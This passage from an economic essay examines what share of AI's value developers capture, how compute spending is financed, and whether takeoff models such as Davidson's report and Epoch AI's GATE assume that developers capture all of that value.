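| Planned compute spending | $447.5 billion in commitments due by the end of 2030 | About $750 billion expected by 2030 |

The mid-2026 revenue figures come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI's spending plan comes from *IPO arms race* (Long, 2026), a Chinese news report. According to the same report, OpenAI raised its forecast from $665 billion and wants 30 gigawatts of compute by 2030. Anthropic's figure covers signed contracts, while OpenAI's is a forecast, so the two plans are not directly comparable.

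OpenAI was probably still losing money in 2026. If it spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025 and that tripled, it would spend roughly $50 billion in 2026, more than its annualised revenue of a little over $40 billion in August. The estimate is rough, but OpenAI's other costs would widen the gap.

### Google, Meta and the Chinese developers

Google's accounts mix income from its AI models with income from its other businesses. A better Gemini model might bring in more advertising or keep an office software customer from leaving, and neither would appear as AI revenue. To calculate Google's capture share, we would need to know how much less it would earn without Gemini, and how much of its compute runs Gemini rather than older services or other companies' models. Google also earns money from Anthropic's growth, as an investor and supplier.

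When Meta's models improve its advertising, the gain appears in its advertising revenue, combined with the effects of more users and higher demand from advertisers. Meta can spend that revenue on AI compute, but we can't tell from its accounts how much of it came from AI.

When Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, their revenue can understate how much those models are used. The coding company Cursor built one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and American companies rent out access to Kimi K3 on their own servers. Moonshot may receive little or nothing from some of this use, so its capture share could be very low even if its models create a lot of value. The same applies to DeepSeek. Neither developer has published accounts as detailed as Anthropic's, and to estimate their capture shares we would also need usage figures from every company that runs their models.

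### A range for the capture share

Estimates of the share of value that developers capture vary widely. The consumer surveys discussed earlier imply that developers capture about 10% of the value of chatbots, though the share could easily be between 5% and 20%. For Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, the only benchmark is Dwarkesh Patel's rough comparison with white-collar wages, which puts the value of the work done per megawatt at $100 million a year. Anthropic earned $42 million to $48 million per megawatt serving customers, or 42% to 48% of that value. If the work is worth four times as much, Anthropic's share is 11% to 12%.

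We can combine consumers and businesses in one calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had annualised revenue of $105 billion in August. About $20 billion of that came from OpenAI's consumers, and American consumers' surplus was $183 billion according to the surveys. We treat the other $85 billion as business revenue, though some of it came from individual subscribers.

| Capture share assumed for businesses | Value to businesses | Value to businesses and consumers | Combined capture share |
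|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $850 billion | $1,053 billion | 10% |
| 50% | $170 billion | $373 billion | 28% |
| 100% | $85 billion | $288 billion | 36% |

The last row describes businesses that gain nothing beyond what they pay, which is plausible. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that for AI investments, "the value didn't arrive." A developer that charges $10 for work worth $10 has a capture share of 100%, but its position is weak because the customer would lose nothing by cancelling.

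The surplus and revenue figures again cover different developers and countries. If the surplus were half as large, the combined share in the middle row would be 37% instead of 28%.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that leading developers capture 10% to 50% of the value their AI creates. Most of the uncertainty comes from the value to businesses, because nobody has measured how much they would pay to keep access to AI. Accounting choices add less. The share matters mainly because it limits how far revenue could rise without AI doing more valuable work. At 10%, a developer with no competitors could in principle earn up to ten times as much from the same work, but at 50% it could earn at most twice as much.

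## When compute can grow without captured revenue

A developer that captures only 10% of the value its AI creates can still add compute quickly if someone else pays for the compute, or if the developer benefits enough from its own use of the AI. Both already happen on a large scale. Investors paid for all of OpenAI's compute growth in 2025, and the leading developers use most of their compute for their own research.

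### What investors have to expect

The developer in the earlier example has 1,000 megawatts, creates $80 billion of value a year, and has other running costs equal to 30% of revenue. At a capture share of 12.5%, it needs $5.5 billion of outside finance a year just to keep its existing chips. The table shows how investors who want a 10% annual return would judge three forecasts.

| Expected capture share | Surplus or shortfall in each of years 1–3 | Surplus or shortfall in each later year | Can investors get their money back? |
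|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% throughout | −$5.5 billion | −$5.5 billion | No |
| 12.5%, then 50% | −$5.5 billion | +$15.5 billion | Yes, in year 5 |
| 25%, then 12.5% | +$1.5 billion | −$5.5 billion | Only up to about $3.7 billion |

The first two developers look identical for three years, but investors who know the forecast will fund only the second. The third is profitable today but can borrow very little. Outside finance therefore depends on the share of value that investors expect the developer to capture later, and a low share today prevents it only if they expect the share to stay low.

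Investors will also accept a developer's permanently low share if the value its AI creates is growing fast enough. At a 12.5% share, this developer breaks even once each megawatt serving customers creates about $357 million of value a year instead of $200 million.

Nobody knows what share of AI's value developers will capture, and lenders and shareholders treat that uncertainty differently. A lender who sees a 50% chance of losing everything would need a promise of $220 after a year on a $100 loan to earn 10% on average. Shareholders can accept the same odds because they own part of the gain if the developer succeeds. Dylan Patel thinks Anthropic would pay 20% interest on its last billion dollars of borrowing, since that is still cheaper than renting compute from SpaceX. At that rate, a lender earns at least 10% on average only if the chance of a total loss is about 8% or less. Lenders have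 mostly preferred to finance large technology companies, which can repay them from other businesses.

### Who paid in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table's cash flow figures come from *Three of five tech giants report negative free cash flow* (Wang, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending.

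| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | −$26.1 billion | $720–740 billion |

These companies' operations therefore brought in roughly $184 billion, enough to pay for about seven-eighths of their capital spending. The calculation is approximate because the companies define capital spending differently. Much of that cash came from advertising, online shopping and office software. A low capture share at the model developers did little to slow this part of the spending, because profits from older businesses paid for it.

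Those profits no longer cover all of the companies' spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion over 12 months. Wang cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P that six large data centre builders will have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and won't recover until 2029. A single quarter's cash flow can be misleading, though. Google's figure includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine and a build-up of chips that it plans to sell, while Microsoft's looks better partly because some of its suppliers delivered data centre capacity late.

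Shareholders have started to object. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it reported results, a loss Chittum puts at $500 billion, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Meta's fell 7%. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, notes that Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities and is creating a new class of shares it could sell. But he concludes that the AI boom now depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it.

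Companies are covering more of the gap with debt. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud and data centre companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). These companies owe more than $4 trillion, including leases, guarantees and other commitments that do not appear as debt in their accounts.

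The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates of over $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years, with about half coming from external financing. Dylan Patel forecasts a similar split for $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029, with companies paying $6 trillion from their own cash and borrowing $5 trillion.

Borrowing that much could make compute more expensive. Patel says Meta has recently borrowed at 5% to 6% and guesses that it would be willing to pay 8%. A rise from 5.5% to 8% would add $125 billion a year to the interest on $5 trillion of debt. For a megawatt with $50 million of servers and networking bought entirely on credit, it would add $1.25 million in the first year. If the owner passed this on, the yearly cost of a megawatt would rise from $12.5 million to $13.75 million, and the break-even capture share in the original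 example would rise from 15.6% to 17.2%.

In November the Bank of England warned that this financing could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the arrangements "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and these features make trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. In July, the Bank had questioned both the size of future productivity gains and companies' ability to make money from AI, according to Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*. Lenders could withdraw if they came to doubt either how much value AI will create or how much of it companies will capture.

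### Ordering compute before the revenue arrives

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described how a developer can be right about AI's future and still go bankrupt after ordering $1 trillion of compute a year. The order, which might run for five years, assumes that Anthropic's annualised revenue keeps growing tenfold a year, from about $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027.

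The table compares that order with a more cautious one of $300 billion a year, ignoring all other costs.

| Revenue growth in 2026 and 2027 | Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall on a $1 trillion order | Shortfall on a $300 billion order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1,000 billion | None | None |
| Slightly slower than tenfold | $800 billion | $200 billion | None |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion | $50 billion |
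| One year behind the tenfold forecast | $100 billion | $900 billion | $200 billion |

In the last row, the developer's revenue may still reach $1 trillion a year later. But to survive until then, it would have to raise $900 billion from investors who had just seen it miss its forecast. That is about three times what the largest technology companies will borrow through AI-related bonds in 2026.

A developer that buys too little compute also loses sales. In Amodei's simplified example, half of the compute serves customers, and each dollar spent on that half supports $3 of revenue. An order of $300 billion can therefore support only $450 billion of revenue, so if customers want to buy $1 trillion of AI, the developer loses $550 billion of sales. Dwarkesh Patel argued that it would also fall behind any competitor that bought more compute. Amodei doubted that the extra compute would improve the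 models enough to justify risking bankruptcy.

So far the optimistic forecast has been close to correct. By Sacra's estimate, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $80 billion at the end of October 2026, and the company had to rent expensive short-term capacity to keep up with demand. A developer that had planned for fivefold growth would have run out of capacity much sooner.

Revenue is harder to forecast for larger compute projects because they must be planned further ahead. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning and use, because renting chips takes almost no time, a data centre takes one or two years, and a new chip factory takes four or five. If revenue could grow threefold to fivefold a year, the high forecast is 1.7 times the low one after one year and 7.7 times after four.

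Epoch AI therefore expected investors to pay for compute in stages and check the returns before each one. It calculated that with longer waits between stages, one developer would reach a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2035 instead of around 2030. The calculation started from OpenAI's compute growing 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's compute spending has since grown about threefold a year, so the slowdown has not happened yet.

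If a developer goes bankrupt, its data centres remain. A new owner can buy them cheaply and rent them out for less, so the original investors have paid for compute that AI revenue never covered. This works only once, because the chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, and investors who lost money on them are unlikely to pay for replacements.

### Investors who can do without a profitable developer

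A cloud company can gain from a developer that never makes a profit. For example, it might buy $10 billion of the developer's shares, and the developer might spend that money renting compute that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. If the shares become worthless, the cloud company has lost $6 billion rather than $10 billion. To break even, it needs to recover only that $6 billion, which it may do through other customers who come to its cloud to use the developer's models.

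This is one way AI financing becomes circular. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales that were paid for with its own money. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google. Some of that growth comes from developers spending investors' money, and that part is weaker evidence of demand than the same growth from banks or hospitals.

Large users of AI have a different reason to pay for compute. Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter to $64.6 billion, an increase of about $53 billion at an annual rate. If what it buys with its $140 billion of capital spending in 2026 lasts five years, the annual cost is $28 billion. AI would have to account for just over half of the revenue growth to cover this, ignoring electricity, staff and interest. Meta could then afford its compute even if it gave its models away, because it captures the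 value through advertising.

Few users are large enough to fund the development of a better model themselves. Suppose one would cost $10 billion to develop and would save 1,000 firms $20 million each. Together the firms would gain $20 billion, but none would pay for the model alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

Governments could solve that problem because they can tax the gains whether they go to developers, deploying firms or their employees. They may also want AI for military or political reasons. Dylan Patel says China already spends more on chip subsidies than all other countries combined, and Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as a way to build faster. But many governments have little room to borrow. The Bank of England reports that government bond yields in several rich countries are near their highest in two decades. Dwarkesh Patel calculates that if American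 interest rates rose by 1 percentage point, interest payments would go from 20% to 25% of federal tax revenue within five years. AI borrowing could itself help push rates up.

### When the developer is its own customer

When the tax firm pays $20 for work worth $100, it keeps $80 of the value. A developer that uses the same model to save $100 of its own researchers' time captures the full $100 in direct benefit and pays only the $5 for compute. It doesn't have to share the benefit with a customer, and a rival can't undercut its price because there is no price.

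The developer still has to pay for the compute with money. If the AI replaces work that the developer was paying someone to do, the saving can cover the bill. If the AI does additional research, it brings in no money until the research produces something useful, but the developer has to pay the data centre's owner in the meantime.

How the developer benefits depends on what the research improves. A more capable model brings in money only when someone buys its work, and competition limits the price. A cheaper way to run the model raises the developer's margin immediately, at least until price cuts pass the saving to customers. A better way to run experiments helps the developer without a sale.

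Such improvements can let a developer get more AI work from its chips without buying more. On the podcast with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel said that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could do three times as much work of the same quality after one year and nine times as much after two. This is probably the most important exception to the link between captured revenue and growth, although the developer must keep paying for the chips and for the research that finds the improvements.

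Rivals can copy many of these ideas. Suppose a developer sells a billion jobs a year and cuts the cost of each from $5 to $4. It gains $1 billion a year for as long as its price stays the same. If rivals find the method after six months and cut their prices by $1, the developer has to match them, and its extra profit totals only $500 million. It can still run more experiments on the same hardware, though, and the copied idea makes compute more productive across the industry.

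A developer could also use its AI to make other products. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Amodei that if drug companies were slow to adopt very capable AI, the AI could start its own company. The developer would then earn the profits from new drugs instead of the much smaller fee for helping to discover them. But it would have to run clinical trials and compete with other drug makers, and patients would still keep part of the value.

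### Evidence that developers are keeping more AI for themselves

Dylan Patel believes that developers began moving compute from customers to research in mid-2026. He reasons that Anthropic was adding more compute each month while its monthly revenue gains had levelled off, so a larger share of the new compute must have gone to research. This evidence is indirect, and price cuts or weaker demand could also have limited revenue gains while customers used just as much compute.

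Even if the research share did rise, Anthropic may not have chosen the increase. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that developers order compute first, and that demand then largely determines how it is split between research and customers. If customers buy less than expected, profits fall and more compute is left for research; if they buy more, research gets less. A developer that appears to be giving up revenue for research may instead have overestimated its sales.

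*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the ones on sale, and a dispute over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

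Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He had already called for slower AI development in September, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on AI capabilities.

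These decisions reduce revenue, but they don't all move compute into research. The 14-day wait and the training delay also slow internal use. Some of the employees Mills describes want companies to stop training new models, and Anthropic told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". If safety concerns grow, developers may lose sales without gaining faster research.

A developer with 4 gigawatts, about Anthropic's size in mid-2026, has 1,600 megawatts serving customers. If a new model would raise annual revenue per megawatt from $50 million to $70 million, delaying its release would cost the developer about $32 billion a year, or $3.7 billion for six weeks. The delay can also lower the price of models already on sale. In the earlier example of a leader six months ahead of its follower, the leader's maximum price falls from $25 a job to about $20 if it delays by six weeks and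 the follower doesn't.

Some withheld models reach customers later. Dylan Patel complained on the podcast that OpenAI had not released Astra, but OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra by September. He expects the gap between internal and public models to widen if AI starts speeding up research, both for safety reasons and because the gap gives the developer a competitive advantage.

### What a gigawatt of research has to earn back

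A developer with 10 gigawatts of compute might use 4 to serve customers and 6 for research. If each megawatt serving customers earns $50 million a year, the developer's annual revenue is $200 billion. If it moves one gigawatt from customers to research for a year, it loses $50 billion of revenue and still pays $12.5 billion for those chips.

A developer would do better to rent an extra gigawatt for research, if it could find one, than to take a gigawatt away from customers. Even at the $25 million to $40 million per megawatt that SpaceX has charged, the rent would be $25 billion to $40 billion, less than the lost revenue. Taking compute from customers makes sense mainly when the developer can't rent more, or when customers don't want all the compute it has, in which case the move costs almost nothing.

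Assume that customers would have used the gigawatt and that the developer gives it back to them after the year. It has to recover $50 billion from its 4 gigawatts of customer-serving compute. If the research gives it an advantage for one year, revenue per megawatt has to be $12.5 million higher than it would otherwise have been, an increase of 25%. An advantage that lasts two years needs to be worth only 12.5%. (This ignores interest, and it assumes that other running costs take the same fraction of the lost and the regained revenue.)

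Amodei uses a logarithmic rule for research, in which each tenfold increase in research compute adds one step of progress. Under this rule, going from 6 to 7 gigawatts adds about 0.067 of a step. The last column shows the factor by which a full step would have to multiply revenue per megawatt for that increase to pay off.

| How long the advantage lasts | Extra revenue needed per megawatt | Required effect of ten times the research compute |
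|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 430 times the revenue per megawatt |
| 1 year | 25% | 28 times |
| 2 years | 12.5% | 5.8 times |
| 5 years | 5% | 2.1 times |

The first two rows are the most realistic because rivals are only a few months behind, and both require enormous gains. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's total compute grew almost tenfold and its revenue per megawatt did not rise, although its rivals were also growing. By this calculation, a developer with willing customers should usually serve them.

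The answer changes if AI does most of the research and progress speeds up in proportion to research compute. Going from 6 to 7 gigawatts then makes progress about 17% faster. If a year of progress normally doubles revenue per megawatt, the extra gigawatt raises it by 12%, and the developer recovers the $50 billion in lost revenue in about two years. Dwarkesh Patel thinks self-improving AI could produce three to six years of progress in one. With six years of progress, the same gigawatt would double revenue per megawatt, and the developer would recover the lost revenue in three months. Dylan Patel doubts that developers make such calculations. He expects their boards to put more compute into research because they believe much more capable AI will be worth far more than current sales.

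Outside investors would have to finance that choice, and they would have to believe that the developer would eventually sell something. Before the move, the developer has $140 billion left after other running costs and owes $125 billion for compute, so it can expand its compute by 12%. Afterwards it has $105 billion left and needs $20 billion of outside finance just to keep its existing compute. If it stopped serving customers, it would need the whole $125 billion from investors every year, equal to about two-fifths of the AI-related bonds that the largest technology companies will issue in 2026.

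## Whether takeoff models assume that all the value is captured

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capability or AI-driven growth accelerates, and each one needs a rule for how much money goes into compute every year. A low capture share could slow that spending by weakening companies' incentive to invest, since others would receive most of the benefit, and by reducing the revenue they have to invest. Most of the models leave out at least one of these effects.

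### Growth models with a fixed saving rate

The simplest growth models in economics assume that people save a fixed fraction of all income and that their savings pay for new equipment:

Investment = s × Y

If the saving rate s is 25% and AI adds $100 billion to total output Y, investment rises by $25 billion. A household that gains $50 from a cheaper tax return adds $12.50 to investment, as much as a developer that earns an extra $50.

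The capture share would matter if developers invested more of their income than other people do. In the tax-return example, the developer had $15 of its $20 left to reinvest, or 75%. Suppose all developers invest at this rate and everyone else invests 20% of what they gain. Total investment then rises by $31 billion if developers capture 20% of the $100 billion, and by $47.5 billion if they capture 50%. The developers' own investment, which is the part most likely to go to compute, rises from $15 billion to $37.5 billion. A model with a single saving rate for the whole economy leaves out this difference, and it also treats investment in chips and in houses as the same.

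### Davidson's assumed rise in spending

In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earn from doing it. Progress in his model depends on the money spent on the largest training run, multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the software. His best guess was that this product has to grow 10,000-fold between the two points. The median time in his simulations was about three years.

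Davidson assumed that spending speeds up after a "wake up", when governments, investors and technology companies recognise what AI could be worth. He argued that systems short of full automation "have the potential to generate many $10s or $100s of trillions per year", while investment in AI was then only in the tens of billions. He expected the wake-up to come by the time AI was producing that much value, and probably much earlier because of impressive demonstrations. In the model, it comes when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, whether or not anyone has paid for it to do so.

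In Davidson's model, spending on hardware research grows at 17% a year after the wake-up instead of about 4%, and spending on software research grows at 25% instead of about 20%. The world's supply of chips grows at 22% a year, doubling in about three years. Davidson based the 22% on TSMC's recent growth, the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He thought chip production would be the limit after the wake-up, and that buyers would be willing to pay for whatever factories could make. He called his growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

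In a footnote to his summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson wrote that the money might come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outside investors attracted by demonstrations, but added, "I don't model either in detail." Spending in his model grows at the same rate whether developers capture 5% of the value or 50%.

The value of AI's work feeds back into spending in one way, regardless of who earns the income. Davidson expressed the cost of the largest training run as a fraction of world output, so if AI raises world economic growth from 3% to 7%, spending on that run grows 4 percentage points faster. The households that save money on their tax returns contribute to this as much as the developer does.

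The model also has a ceiling. Davidson let annual spending on compute rise to 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion. He reasoned that wages take about 60% of output, and that once AI does the work of human brains, "we might pay a comparable % of GDP to rent chips". He then cut the figure to 10% to allow for the other costs of running AI and for the chance that people will pay less for AI's work than they now pay in wages. (The report still mentions 30% in places.)

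If developers have to pay for the compute themselves, they can reach the spending ceiling only if they capture enough of the value AI creates. If AI's work were worth 60% of world output, they would need revenue of at least 10% of output, which is a capture share of 17%. If other running costs took 30% of revenue, the capture share would have to be at least 24%. Both shares are within the range estimated for developers today, so the ceiling is not unreasonable. It also rarely matters in the simulations, because AI usually automates all cognitive tasks before spending gets that high.

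In Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out AI's own contribution to research, takeoff lasts about eight years. Of the four tenfold increases needed, one comes from using a larger fraction of the world's chips in a single training run. The other three come at a rate of about 0.4 a year, of which growth in the number of chips supplies roughly 0.1. If a lack of money stopped the number of chips from growing, the rate would fall to about 0.3 a year and takeoff would last about ten years. A real shortage would cut research spending too, so the delay would be longer, but better software and hardware would still provide much of the progress.

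### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the AI 2027 scenario with several supporting forecasts. One of these, the *Compute Forecast*, estimates chip production from supply-chain bottlenecks. It also projects that the leading AI company's revenue and costs will both grow about threefold a year, and that the company will use around 10 gigawatts of power by December 2027.

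Revenue can grow as fast as compute without paying for it. OpenAI's compute and revenue also grew at similar rates from 2023 to 2025, and investors still had to cover a large shortfall.

Revenue would limit compute in the forecast only if a company that earned less also bought fewer chips. The fact that the revenue and compute projections rise together does not establish this. Since the estimate of total compute starts from what factories can make, the most natural reading is that revenue is used to check whether the leading company can afford its share.

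### GATE and its social planner

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of the world economy in which investment adds computing power, more computing power lets AI automate more tasks, and automation raises output. Some of the extra output pays for more investment. The tasks that AI can't yet do limit output, because a large supply of one kind of work only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

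A social planner makes all the decisions. This is an imagined decision-maker who allocates every resource for the good of everyone, which in GATE means making people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. At each moment the planner divides world output among five uses:

Consumption + chips and data centres + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ world output

This constraint doesn't tie AI spending to what AI companies earn. The planner also counts every benefit of AI, whoever receives it. Suppose some research costs $50 and will produce $100 of benefits, of which a developer could capture $20. The developer would turn it down, but the planner would pay for it and could take the $50 from anyone's income. GATE therefore assumes full capture both in the incentive to invest and in the money available to invest.

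Potlogea and Ho reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that, with the default settings, the planner's best choice is to invest about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. That is 125 times the $200 billion that Epoch AI used in the model's documentation as a rough figure for actual spending on compute in 2024.

Potlogea and Ho explain the size of the investment by how much full automation would be worth. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do much of that work. If we ignore interest, getting a gain of $50 trillion a year six months sooner is worth $25 trillion. A developer that expected to capture 25% of the gain would value those six months at about $6 trillion.

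Potlogea and Ho thought the default results far too aggressive. They considered the model's prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, for example. GATE has three optional additions that make it more cautious:

- The R&D wedge makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, as a company would if rivals and customers received some of them.
- Investor uncertainty gives the planner doubts about how far automation can go. In the runs below, the planner sees a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
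- Labour frictions stop workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs.

| Additions switched on | Initial AI investment | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% of world output | Can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks |
| R&D wedge of 10 | Almost unchanged | – |
| R&D wedge of 10 and investor uncertainty | About 15% of world output | – |
| All three | – | 12% a year at 40% automation |

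Even with all three additions, growth passes 30% a year around the point of full automation. The 15% of world output in the third row comes to about $16 trillion, while actual capital spending on AI is only now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

The second row uses a wedge of 10, which is a much weaker assumption than a capture share of 10%. So the row doesn't show that developers would still want to invest almost $25 trillion if they could keep only a tenth of the benefits, or that a low capture share is no obstacle to rapid growth.

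### What a wedge of 10 means

In GATE, the efficiency of AI hardware improves at a rate that depends on research spending. With the wedge included, the planner's estimate of that rate is:

g = θ × H^(−φ) × (I ÷ ξ)^λ

H is current hardware efficiency, and φ measures how much harder improvements become as H rises. I is annual research spending, λ measures how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and θ is a constant that fits the formula to past progress. When the wedge, ξ, is 10, the planner acts as if $10 of research spending bought only as much progress as $1 really does. Software research follows the same formula with its own constants.

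*GATE* gives the wedge as a formula for the effect of one more dollar of research:

∂g/∂I = θ × λ × H^(−φ) × (I ÷ ξ)^(λ−1)

This appears to be missing a factor of 1 ÷ ξ, which follows from the first formula. Without it, a larger wedge would make research look more worthwhile, because λ is less than 1. The calculations below include the factor.

Epoch AI set λ at 0.14 for hardware, so ten times the research spending makes hardware improve only 1.38 times as fast. A planner who believes that nine-tenths of the money has no effect still expects 72% as much progress. But a developer that captures 10% of the value would count only 10% of the benefit. The table shows how much the planner and the developer would each cut hardware research if nothing else in the model changed.

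| | Planner with a wedge of 10 | Developer that captures 10% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the return on research that counts | 72% | 10% |
| Hardware research spending, compared with no wedge | 69% | 7% |
| Direct effect on chip purchases | None | Lower return on each chip |
| Money available | All world output | Revenue and outside finance |

Even if λ were 0.4, the planner would count 40% of the return, so the wedge has to be much larger than 10 to represent a company that keeps a tenth of the value.

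Epoch AI's paper and documentation differ on what happens after the planner decides. In the paper, research turns out to be more productive than the planner expected, but the planner sticks to the original plan. The documentation describes the wedge as also reducing the real benefits of research, and calls it conservative for that reason. If the documentation is right, the wedge slows technical progress more than a lack of capture would, but still leaves the planner with a strong incentive to buy chips.

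The wedge has no direct effect on chip purchases, which are a large part of total investment. Epoch AI's launch post for the model, *GATE* (2025), suggested that investment in compute alone might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Investor uncertainty lowers the expected return on both chips and research, which may be why it reduces total investment so much more than the wedge does. A capture share that applied to both would probably also have a larger effect than the wedge.

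### Why chips might not need a wedge

Applying the wedge only to research has a good economic argument behind it. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, pointed out that if markets were complete enough, a planner and a market would choose the same investment, except where the benefits of research spill over to others. A complete market would let people trade and finance anything worth having, including next year's compute.

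Developers can capture a small share of the value and still buy enough chips. In the earlier example of competing developers, the price of a job fell to its $5 cost and developers captured only 10% of the value. Customers still bought every job worth more than $5. Each extra chip paid for itself because the last job it did was worth about what that job cost. The customers' large surplus came from the more valuable jobs, which developers would have done anyway.

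The argument doesn't work as well for training. If competition pushes the price of a job down to the cost of running the model, nothing is left to pay for creating the model. GATE applies the wedge only to spending on research that improves hardware and software efficiency, not to the compute used for training and experiments that make AI more capable. This is a large omission, because research uses most of a leading developer's compute.

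Complete markets would also provide unlimited finance for worthwhile projects. If households expected large gains from AI, someone could in principle get them to pay for the compute now. In practice, developers have to borrow against their own future revenue. We could put this into GATE by adding a second constraint:

AI investment ≤ capture share × value created + outside finance

Suppose AI had already automated a tenth of the world's $50 trillion of paid work, creating $5 trillion of value a year. If developers captured 25% of that value, they would earn $1.25 trillion. They would need almost $24 trillion of outside funding to invest $25 trillion in a single year. Dylan Patel expects the industry to borrow about $5 trillion from 2024 to 2029.

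With such a constraint, output might still grow by 12% at 40% automation, but the economy could take much longer to reach 40%. The result is the growth rate of output at that point on a path that the planner chose and could fund. It does not show that companies would have followed the same path.

### What GATE's authors and reviewers think

Potlogea and Ho considered whether low capture explains why companies invest so much less than the planner would. They concluded that "this doesn't seem like the full story", partly because the wedge made so little difference. They suggested that investors may also expect regulation or high taxes on AI profits, and may doubt that robots will soon be able to do physical work. Investors may also be slow to believe in a future very different from the past, or may see mistakes in GATE that its authors don't. Potlogea and Ho could not say which reason mattered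 most, but they took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

*GATE* may be right that more investment would benefit people overall, even if developers could never recover the cost. The paper lists the lack of competing companies in its model as a significant limitation. The model also has no prices, wages or interest rates, and it cannot represent a company that delays releasing an AI model for strategic reasons. *GATE* argues that assuming a single planner may still give a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive, but it leaves other market structures for later work.

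Epoch AI also advised against reading the numbers as forecasts. Its launch post put the default investment at 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, and called this unrealistic. The later figures of 24% and $25 trillion come from the same model, so the exact amount depends on how and when someone runs it.

Golub wanted the authors to study more kinds of wedge, including taxes and subsidies, because investment is so important in the model. He also noted that competition could make companies invest too much. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, each company may spend heavily to improve its chance of becoming a monopoly. Companies can therefore spend very heavily even when the industry captures little of the value, if each company expects to be the exception. Golub added that AI research can harm people, for example through weapons or loss of control, so it is not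 obvious that companies do too little of it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* that GATE showed better than earlier models how automation makes money that then pays for chip factories. This is true of the economy as a whole, but the money in GATE is total output, which no company has to earn first. Greenblatt's main objection was that the paper made "fatal assumptions" about research that amounted to ignoring AI systems much faster or better than people. GATE also rules out a rapid takeoff through software alone, in which developers would benefit from using AI internally without selling its work. It may therefore overstate both how easily developers can pay for chips and how much progress depends on new ones.

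*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate, and calculates the best share of total output to invest in AI. That share falls at first because new ideas become harder to find, then rises as automation spreads. Like GATE, this more recent model optimizes investment for the economy as a whole and does not separately account for what developers can earn.

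### Inferring growth from what companies spend

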